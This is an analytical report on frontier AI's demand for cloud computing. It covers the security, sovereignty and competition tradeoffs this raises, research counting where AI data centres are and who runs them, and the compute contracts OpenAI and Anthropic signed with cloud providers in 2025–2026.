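# Frontier AI's demand for cloud computing and the tradeoffs between security, sovereignty and competition

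## Frontier AI's demand for cloud computing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Building and running them takes enormous amounts of processing capacity (compute), most of it on specialised chips in data centres. Google mostly owns the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

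Governments want this rented computing to be secure, to stay under their own law and not to depend on a handful of firms, most of them American. These goals conflicted well before anyone trained a large language model in the cloud. It is less clear whether AI has made the conflict more severe or only increased its scale.

### What a cloud company rents out

Cloud computing is the sale of computing as a metered service. The customer specifies a job, such as storing files or running a program for six hours, and pays for what the job uses. The provider finds the machines, monitors them for faults and moves the work if something breaks. In *Cloudbusting*, an issue brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sara Ann Brackett (2025) gives the usual example of the appeal: a shop whose website gets busy around the holidays no longer has to own machines that sit idle for the rest of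 the year.

Most cloud services are multi-tenant, meaning that many customers' work runs on the same physical machines. Software keeps each customer's work separate, often by running it in a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer. Sharing machines keeps prices low, but a flaw in this separation can expose one customer's work to another.

A cloud customer with enough money can rent machines for its exclusive use, and the big AI developers rent whole sites this way. Training a frontier model requires a dedicated cluster of many thousands of closely connected chips that work on one calculation for weeks. Much of Anthropic's compute is at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana. At the end of 2025, the campus had computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, the AI processor that Epoch AI uses as its unit of measurement.

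Providers group their data centres into regions, each covering one area, and divide each region into availability zones, which they build so that an outage in one zone does not take down the others. They advise customers to spread important systems over several zones and regions. A data localization rule, which requires data or its processing to stay within a territory, limits which regions a customer may use. In a small country, that may leave one region or none.

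The largest cloud providers are called hyperscalers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud hold about two-thirds of the market, according to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress. Newer companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, mainly rent out AI chips. Some have close ties to established companies. Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, Brackett notes, and the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and Lambda.

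### One model's path through the cloud

In pretraining, a Claude model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text and code. This produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the training process shifts the weights towards the attempts that score well. Anthropic does this work on rented machines, some of which run under AWS software for managing very large clusters. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's processors and Google's TPUs.

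Once a model is trained, running it for users is called inference. Anthropic serves some customers itself, on machines it rents. Others use Claude through Bedrock, AWS's catalogue of models, and deal only with Amazon. Microsoft similarly sells OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI receives a share of the revenue from those sales but does not control the machines. Epoch AI estimates that counting this kind of cloud-hosted service would raise each lab's compute by about a quarter. The hyperscalers also develop their own models, so a company that rents machines to a lab may also distribute the lab's models and compete with it.

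A training run can be located anywhere with enough land and power, because no user is waiting for a response. The World Bank points out that inference slows down as the distance between the user and the data centre grows. Inference also processes the customer's own prompts and documents, so rules about where data must stay mostly affect inference. The weights can be stolen at either stage, from any machine that holds a copy.

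### How large the demand is

Before about 2010, the compute used to train AI models doubled roughly every two years. With the arrival of deep learning, the doubling time fell to about six months, according to the World Bank, or a fourfold increase each year. Epoch AI reports similar growth for frontier language models, at four to five times a year, but warns that little data exists on closed models after early 2025.

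The computing capacity behind these models has grown at a comparable pace. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Its computing power grew faster still because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI puts it at around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Anthropic had less, probably somewhat over a million, but its spending has since risen faster than OpenAI's. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

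The split of this demand between training and inference used to be guesswork, but Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing now gives one good data point. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to the estimate in Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most went on research and development, which covers training runs and the experiments around them, even though paid use of Anthropic's models grew very quickly. These figures cover only one company over half a year, so the split may differ across the industry, and it may also change. The World Bank expects that inference could in time need more compute than training. Suppliers are already getting more inference out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running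 AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Cloud companies are the first to pay for this construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses company results to put the combined capital investments of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year before. The four plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years ago. Without Meta, which builds mainly for itself, the planned total is $585–595 billion, of which Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Google for $195–205 billion and Microsoft for $170 billion. Few companies can afford a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates costs $38 billion before it opens.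 The spending is straining even the hyperscalers. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these four firms and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Frontier models account for only part of the demand for AI compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together only 15 to 20 per cent. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models (those whose makers publish the weights), and other systems such as those that choose the posts in an Instagram feed. The labs' share is rising, though. If two companies with a fifth of the total kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent within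 five years. This extrapolation is naive, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but it shows how quickly the labs could take up the compute that others now use.

Supply already appears tight. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Microsoft trimmed its spending plan in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

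Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set capability records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally assumed. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed the figure on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He attributed it to rapid algorithmic progress, or better training methods, and argued that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives some of the evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, with the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

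Anthropic's statement that most Claude models in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training is consistent with the very largest having used more, as Vladimir Nesov observed in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms but also called compute an important foundation of AI research, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

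By rough arithmetic, the final training run accounts for only a small part of a lab's huge computing bill. The rest goes on experiments, failed runs, other models and users. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy 100,000 chips for about a month. A million chips, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, would need three days.

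Algorithmic progress has so far not reduced total demand for compute. Anthropic reports unusually efficient training, yet its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that compute costs rose to 58 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes the pattern as a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. As compute gets cheaper, more uses become worth paying for, so total spending rises.

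The disclosure matters more for who can take part. If a cluster of modest size is enough to train a very capable model, then a country or mid-sized cloud company that knows the methods needs less than one would expect from the capital spending figures, and would be under less pressure to depend on a hyperscaler. But, as backslashN pointed out, plans to control dangerous AI by monitoring the largest clusters work less well if smaller, unmonitored ones are enough.

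### Security, sovereignty and competition

For a cloud customer, security means that nobody steals or tampers with its data, programs or model weights, and that the service keeps running. The threat may be an outside attacker, an accident, or a provider that looks at material it should not see. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to govern the digital systems it depends on and to keep using them. Competition means that customers can choose among several suppliers and switch between them without ruinous cost, and that new suppliers can enter the market.

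Security, sovereignty and competition often support one another, though they can also conflict. A second supplier is useful when the first breaks down, and European governments have promoted local cloud companies partly because they worry about American companies' dominance of the market.

Ukraine faced a conflict between sovereignty and security in 2022. Its rules kept government data inside the country, where Russian missiles could destroy it. As Russia prepared to invade, the government therefore suspended the rules and moved essential records to cloud infrastructure abroad.

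The tradeoff between security and competition arises from the size of cloud providers. The World Bank credits the largest providers with advanced abilities to detect and respond to attacks, but warns that concentration can weaken competition and lock customers in. An AI company that takes its work to a neocloud helps a challenger grow, but also entrusts its model weights to a newer firm. Brackett says that these newcomers, as a group, have yet to build a long record of security and reliability.

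South Korea's certification scheme for government cloud services puts sovereignty in conflict with competition. It requires national encryption algorithms that few people use outside Korea. This gives the state its own standard, but any foreign provider must rebuild part of its product before bidding, which leaves Korean agencies with fewer bidders.

None of these examples involves AI. AI's demand raises the amount of money at stake, creates a new and very valuable target for theft, and causes a chip shortage that weakens buyers' bargaining position.

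### Can location and nationality stand in for trust?

Much of the policy debate is about what should make a government trust a cloud service. Brackett objects to the common practice of judging a service by where its servers and its owner's headquarters are located. Lawmakers favor these facts because they are easy to check, but in her view they are weak evidence of whether an attacker can get in. For example, a container escape, in which an intruder breaks out of the software compartment around one customer's program, works the same way whatever country the server is in. Laws based only on a provider's nationality also reward companies for setting up proxies and roundabout legal structures that satisfy the rule without improving security.

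Brackett's second claim is that segmentation, the division of cloud infrastructure, its staff or its users by country, sector or nationality, may not improve security as policymakers tend to assume. Different providers can make the same mistake. The security firm Wiz found similar vulnerabilities in Azure and Google Cloud, which had each independently adapted the same open-source database. Attackers also use stolen passwords to move between organizations. Defenders who can see only one national segment miss warning signs in the others, while attackers are getting faster. In one Google Cloud report she cites, the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from 32 days to five.

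Restrictions on staff can also go wrong. The US Defense Department limited who could work on its cloud systems. In 2025, the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had met the requirement by using "digital escorts", people with security clearances, to supervise engineers, some of them in China. The escorts lacked the expertise to follow what the engineers were doing. Microsoft has reportedly stopped the practice for the department. The episode supports Brackett's point that a location rule can produce a workaround worse than the original problem, though defenders of such rules could fairly blame the enforcement.

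Some of her other evidence is weaker. For the cost of duplicating staff and infrastructure, she relies on filings by industry groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, which has a stake in the issue. Her argument about AI is closer to a forecast than a finding. She expects customers desperate for scarce chips to overlook security requirements, and the network of new specialised providers to complicate information sharing after an incident. She concludes that AI's reliance on the cloud will make the existing tradeoffs harder. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about the market, and she does not point to a breach that the rush for AI chips caused.

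Brackett wants governments to demand proof that they can check repeatedly, instead of setting location rules. Providers would have to share security data with governments. Customers could use confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it, to confirm remotely what is running on a rented machine. She concedes that such hardware is not yet widely available or cheap. If a government does restrict providers, she wants it to publish a list of those it excludes well in advance, because companies plan their data centres years ahead.

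People who favour sovereignty rules worry mostly about which government a cloud provider must obey. They can accept that an American hyperscaler keeps out criminals better than a local firm would, and still object that it must obey the American government. A state can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over data or to stop serving a customer. Technical assurance partly protects against the first kind of order, since a provider cannot disclose data it cannot read. It does not protect against the second, because neither encryption nor proof that the right software is running helps a customer whose account the provider has closed. On this view, a provider's nationality matters directly rather than as a proxy, because it determines whose orders the provider must follow.

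Brackett partly addresses this by arguing that foreign critics read too much into the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law on data that providers hold abroad, because it kept the warrant requirement for the content of communications. She also urges Washington to publish more about its requests. Her points bear on how often disclosure happens and under what safeguards, but they do not change the power to end service. Her account also shows that the United States itself treats nationality as grounds for concern when the provider is Chinese. American officials examined Alibaba's cloud business as a security risk, and they worry about Chinese providers partly because China requires technology companies to tell the state about software flaws they discover.

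The two camps disagree less about the location of data centres than it seems. A data centre in France that belongs to an American company does little for either camp, because its software has the same bugs as anywhere else and its owner is still subject to American courts. They disagree about the provider's nationality, depending on whether a government thinks a hack or an order from an ally is more likely. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports, which is why so many governments feel they have to weigh these risks.

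AI gives governments somewhat more reason to fear being cut off. A ministry can keep a second copy of its files elsewhere, as Ukraine did. But if it relies on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, it can't keep a copy of the model, because it never receives the weights. Open-weight models avoid this problem, since anyone with enough chips can run them domestically. Epoch AI judges them to be not too far behind closed models in quality, which may be good enough for some governments.

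## Who controls the world's AI data centres

A state can claim authority over a data centre on two main grounds. The territorial principle of international law covers what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle covers its citizens and companies even when they act abroad. If an American company runs a data centre in Sweden, both governments have a claim. A legal claim alone does not give a state control, which, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out, also depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the state can enforce its orders.

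Researchers have counted the world's AI computing on both grounds, and the results differ a good deal.

### Counting by location

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every cloud region that AWS, Microsoft, Google and China's Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered customers in October 2023. They also recorded which of five Nvidia processors customers could rent in each region, and found only the H100 (2023), A100 (2020) and V100 (2017).

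Researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 in 30 countries had at least one of the AI chips they looked for. China had 27 of them, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52. The American regions had much better chips, partly because of US export controls. Eight American regions offered the H100, as did one in the Netherlands. No region in China offered it, and most there relied on the V100.

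The researchers then sorted countries into three groups by their best chip. The "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, which are powerful enough for training. It consisted of the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, France, Britain and India. The 13 countries in the "Compute South", including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, had only V100s, which can run finished models but are slow for training. Everywhere else was the "Compute Desert", where none of the six companies' cloud regions had AI chips. It included many rich countries. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, reports in *The geography of AI compute* that only 17 of its 38 members hosted any such chips.

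The authors argue that these groups can regulate different things. A Compute North country could require an audit before anyone trains a model in a local cloud region. A Compute South country could decide which finished models run within its borders, but would have little influence over how developers make them. This assumes that developers will not train their models elsewhere, but the authors' interviews with ten experts suggest that they can. Cloud companies put their largest clusters in the United States because the first big customers were there. Developers in other countries could then send their training jobs to those clusters with little loss of performance, so local demand did not always lead to local clusters.

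### Counting by operator

Lehdonvirta and colleagues left the provider's nationality to later research. Richardson and colleagues examined it for 775 data centre projects outside the United States. The projects, some only planned, are in 123 countries and represent $360 billion of investment. To find them, Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, in mid-2024 whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the answer was unclear, they searched Google and trade databases. They took their data from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed all of it by hand.

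A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. The team started from a list of well-known cloud companies and checked each case, removing firms that supplied only money or hardware. Few projects disclose their chips, so the team used reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
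|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than a fifth of the AI data centre projects but account for nearly half of the investment, because their projects are large. Of the investment with an American or Chinese operator, American firms account for all of it in 26 countries and Chinese firms account for all of it in eight.

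The authors use these shares to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity American law might reach. Synergy Research Group, a firm of market analysts, puts 54 per cent of that capacity inside the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent brings the total to 76 per cent, and the figure for AI data centres is 80 per cent.

These totals are rough. Synergy's 54 per cent is for hyperscale data centres, in which American firms specialise, though *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives a similar share, roughly half, for data centres of all kinds. Investment with no known operator is a larger problem. If American firms run three-quarters of it, as they do of the rest, the total rises from 76 to 89 per cent. Correcting for missing Chinese data would lower the total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts China's share of global AI compute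 at 15 per cent. If China has that share of the world's capacity and American firms operate none of it, the total falls to about 70 per cent. The wording of the search question may also have favoured projects that governments advertise as sovereign.

One headline finding is that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the investment outside the United States, but this figure wrongly counts Chinese firms in China as foreign. Without them, the share is about 49 per cent.

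American operators account for about 75 per cent of investment with a known operator, both for AI and overall. Their share in the table is higher for AI, at 56 per cent compared with 48 per cent overall, because AI projects have fewer gaps in the data. AI projects rely more on American equipment, however. When companies in any role are counted, including hardware suppliers, American firms took part in 68 per cent of all investment and 93 per cent of AI investment. Every AI project with public information about its GPUs used American designs.

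### Three levels of control

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate these kinds of dependence by asking how much AI compute a country has on its territory, what nationality the data centres' owners are, and what nationality the chip suppliers are. Their data come from a second census, which added three European providers (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud) to the original six. Together the nine hold about 70 per cent of the world market.

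ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries have AI chips on their territory, and 24 of those countries have chips suitable for training. Of the 132 regions with AI chips, the United States has 26, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil is the only South American country with any. The 2023 census also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so it would be risky to treat the two censuses as a trend.

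At the second level, the provider's nationality, the list shortens to the United States, China and a handful of European countries. The researchers caution that smaller local firms outside their sample may still matter in their home markets. At the third level, only the United States and China remain. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford data, reports that American chipmakers account for over 95 per cent of the world's AI accelerators.

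Further up the supply chain, the United States is not self-sufficient either. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML.

The levels matter for policy because a measure that helps at one level may do nothing at another. A government that persuades Microsoft to build locally gets more compute on its soil and a more secure supply, but it also gets another foreign operator, and the data centre uses electricity, water and land.

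### Britain at each level

Britain looks strong on the first level. The 2023 census placed it in the Compute North and counted two regions there that offered A100s. According to the Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament…*, the school's researchers told members of Parliament in July 2026 that the country hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

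On the second level, the same researchers estimate that Britain has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity, or a fortieth of what it hosts. Foreign cloud companies own and operate nearly all the rest of the capacity in Britain. They run it through a control plane, the software that starts machines, assigns them to customers and shuts them down. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. The researchers do not explain in the announcement how they measured sovereign control, and a looser definition would give a larger figure, but even if it were several times larger, Britain would still control much less than it hosts.

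According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second) within a year of the government's AI action plan of January 2025. The most prominent system is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. It is on British soil and publicly owned, but it runs on Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and so depends on an American supplier.

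Isambard-AI is also small. It draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes British policy as buying domestic inference, national models, talent and the ability to evaluate models. A £750 million national supercomputer is due in 2030.

Relying on a chipmaker is arguably less dangerous than relying on a cloud company, because a cut-off takes longer to do harm. A cloud company can close an account in minutes. If Nvidia stopped selling to Britain, the processors in Bristol would keep working, although repairs and software updates would become harder and the machine would gradually fall behind.

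### What the counts leave out

Finland shows how misleading a count of cloud regions can be. In 2023 it had one region and no GPUs in it, which puts it in the Compute Desert. Yet the Finnish town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a supercomputer that belongs to a joint undertaking of European governments and has 11,912 GPUs. (They come from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia but also an American company, so LUMI reduces dependence on one supplier without changing the supplier's nationality.)

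Private clusters, such as Meta's, are a bigger omission because the census excludes them entirely. The 2023 count also left out Google's TPU chips, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues think are a significant part of all AI compute. A list of regions open to any customer reveals little about campuses that a provider has dedicated to one lab, such as Amazon's Project Rainier for Anthropic. The censuses are therefore weakest on frontier training, the activity that gives the Compute North its name.

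They also do not show how many chips a region has. Providers treat this as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts would give Lehdonvirta's team a number. Some said certain regions have so few GPUs that only a small number of customers can use them at once. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so the American lead would probably be larger if measured in chips.

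None of these studies measures actual use either. A GPU in São Paulo counts as Brazilian compute whether a local hospital is using it, a foreign company has booked it for the year or it is idle. This is a serious gap for a government that wants computing for its own researchers and ministries, and closing it would require data from the providers. Norway has made a start by requiring data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

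The OECD now runs an automated version of the census. Its software queries the providers' systems for the chips they offer in each availability zone, not just in each region. It then sorts the zones into four tiers by their best chip, from those fit for training to those of no use for AI. The automated version can be updated frequently and adds Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. But the top tier includes both Nvidia's A100 and its much newer B300, so a zone with a few old chips ranks equally with one that has thousands of new ones. The census covers seven providers so far. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, but until then its figures leave out the neoclouds.

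### Ownership and operation

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which consists of jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what it should do next, check that decision and carry it out. Cruzes argues that operational sovereignty determines who can really use AI at scale. A state may own a data centre full of processors and still get nothing from it if the grid cannot supply enough power or if only a foreign contractor can operate the software.

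In a companion paper, *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), Cruzes turns the physical side of this into a test of which computing jobs a place could run given its power, water, carbon limits and network links. Under this test, a place that could run none has no sovereign AI capacity, however many chips it has bought. Cruzes gives networks a large role. He is an engineer at Ciena, which makes network equipment, though he writes in a personal capacity. His argument is conceptual and he does not apply the test to real countries, so it cannot yet replace the counts.

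The case for operational control seems strongest in software. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reviewed the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and found that they can increase a country's control over its computing, its data and the models it runs. But buyers "remain structurally dependent" on the sellers, according to the study, as quoted by CIO Dive. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that national data centres only move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

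In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare these buyers to Middle Eastern states in the twentieth century, which had oil under their soil but had granted foreign companies exclusive rights over the land. They worry that technology firms will define sovereignty as whatever the firms sell. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies come to supply one.

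Ownership still matters, because the owner chooses the operator and can usually replace it, and a local operating company with an American parent may have to follow the parent's instructions. Operational control matters most on the day of a dispute, when somebody has to keep the machines running, but ownership matters more over the following years. Governments increasingly ask for both. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a December 2025 commentary, reports that many countries now insist on full operational control of their sovereign clouds and that some also want majority local ownership.

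Such demands may leave a country with less computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues see a tradeoff between freedom from foreign legal claims and access to large, modern facilities, because American firms operate so many of those facilities. They also found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers, in 12 per cent of the projects they studied, with rates of 25 per cent in France and 36 per cent in Russia. They did not compare local operators with American ones, so it remains unknown whether requiring a local operator makes a project riskier.

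## The compute contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic

The labs' own contracts provide some of the information about frontier training that the censuses lack, and many more of these contracts became public in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had to disclose its main supply agreements before it could sell shares, and did so in a prospectus that it filed on 26 October and amended several times before its stock market listing on 19 November. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so outsiders know about its contracts only from announcements and its suppliers' accounts.

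OpenAI and Anthropic dominate this market. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) tracks signed contracts for AI computing worth $1.57 trillion, of which OpenAI accounts for $730 billion and Anthropic for $672 billion. Microsoft, the next-largest buyer, has signed for $71 billion. These figures are the contracts' face values and include ceilings that a buyer may never reach.

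### Who supplies whom

OpenAI had signed its two largest contracts by the end of 2025. It agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft when it restructured that October. It also agreed to buy about $300 billion from Oracle, a database company with a small cloud business, as part of the Stargate data centre programme. Its first contract with AWS, announced in November 2025, was for $38 billion over seven years. Amazon's contracts with the two labs now total $248 billion, by AIStockWire's count. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras total another $42 billion.

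Anthropic made most of its commitments later. In November 2025 it agreed to spend at least $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure, according to the financing timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and that minimum has since risen to $44.9 billion. Its current contracts with Google and Amazon date from March and April 2026. The Google minimum rose by almost $7 billion between the first version of the prospectus and the second, a week later. The terms below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

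| Anthropic's supplier | Amount | Period | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Owed regardless of use |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Owed regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Owed regardless of use, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
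| Google and others, for more TPUs | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

The first three contracts, which total $276 billion, are the firmest. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

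Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, which also owns the rival AI lab xAI, is much less binding. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running in December 2026. If either company cancelled at the first opportunity, the payments would end around the middle of 2027, with well over half of the $120.5 billion unspent. Two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, have contracts worth up to $86 billion, according to Parekh (2026), *AI*, which breaks down an earlier draft filing.

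Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totalled $900.9 billion in its amendment of 10 November. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of the total is rent on leases that had not yet started. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord obtaining permits or finance. AIStockWire, whose own tally is narrower, classifies $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and $218 billion as partly cancellable.

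It is harder to say how much OpenAI is obliged to pay. Of its $730 billion in contracts, $688 billion is with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and no public document states whether OpenAI could cancel those. Its spending plans, which it could cut without necessarily breaching a contract, have also changed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, spoke in November 2025 of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI then gave investors a figure of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

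### From investment to data centre

Cloud customers have long promised a minimum spend in return for a discount. The labs' contracts are unusual in that the seller often invests in the buyer, as Amazon has in Anthropic.

In April 2026 Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and promised up to $20 billion more, in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones for computing capacity. In the same month Anthropic committed to the ten-year contract with AWS. Amazon could then add that contract to its backlog, the value of signed orders it has yet to deliver. A large backlog gives Amazon a reason to build data centres, and investors and lenders a reason to finance them. As each site opens, Anthropic starts paying and the backlog turns into revenue.

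Amazon also profits as a shareholder if Anthropic's value rises. In the first nine months of 2026, it booked gains of $62.9 billion on private investments, mostly from its Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

Some of the money a cloud company invests in these deals comes back to it as sales, which is why critics call them circular. But the investments are much smaller than the contracts. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, or 16 per cent of what Anthropic must pay it. Google has invested about $33 billion, or 27 per cent. Even if Anthropic spent all of this on the investors' clouds, it would still have to get most of what it owes from customers, other investors or lenders.

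Some of the promised finance may also be hardest to get when Anthropic needs it most. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion on request, but it can defer part of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them so far. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with TPUs, will lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent on the chips. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the loan carries 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. This lowers Anthropic's payments now but increases the amount it must eventually repay.

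### Backlogs that depend on two customers

AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's minimum equals 19 per cent of that, and OpenAI's contracts equal 24 per cent. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion (Mark, 2026, *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*), and its contract with OpenAI equals about 45 per cent of it. These percentages are slightly too high if the labs have already used some of what they ordered. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog. One or two labs therefore account for roughly two-fifths of future orders at each of the three companies.

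The labs' own customers have committed to spend far less than the labs have committed to spend on compute. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June, Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

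Anthropic looks able to pay its suppliers for the coming year. It owes them $70.7 billion over that period, about as much as it would take in if revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17.0 billion. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. After the coming year, its revenue needs to grow to cover both its suppliers and its staff. The $451.6 billion due to suppliers by 2030 implies average payments of around $117 billion a year from October 2027, which is 1.7 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

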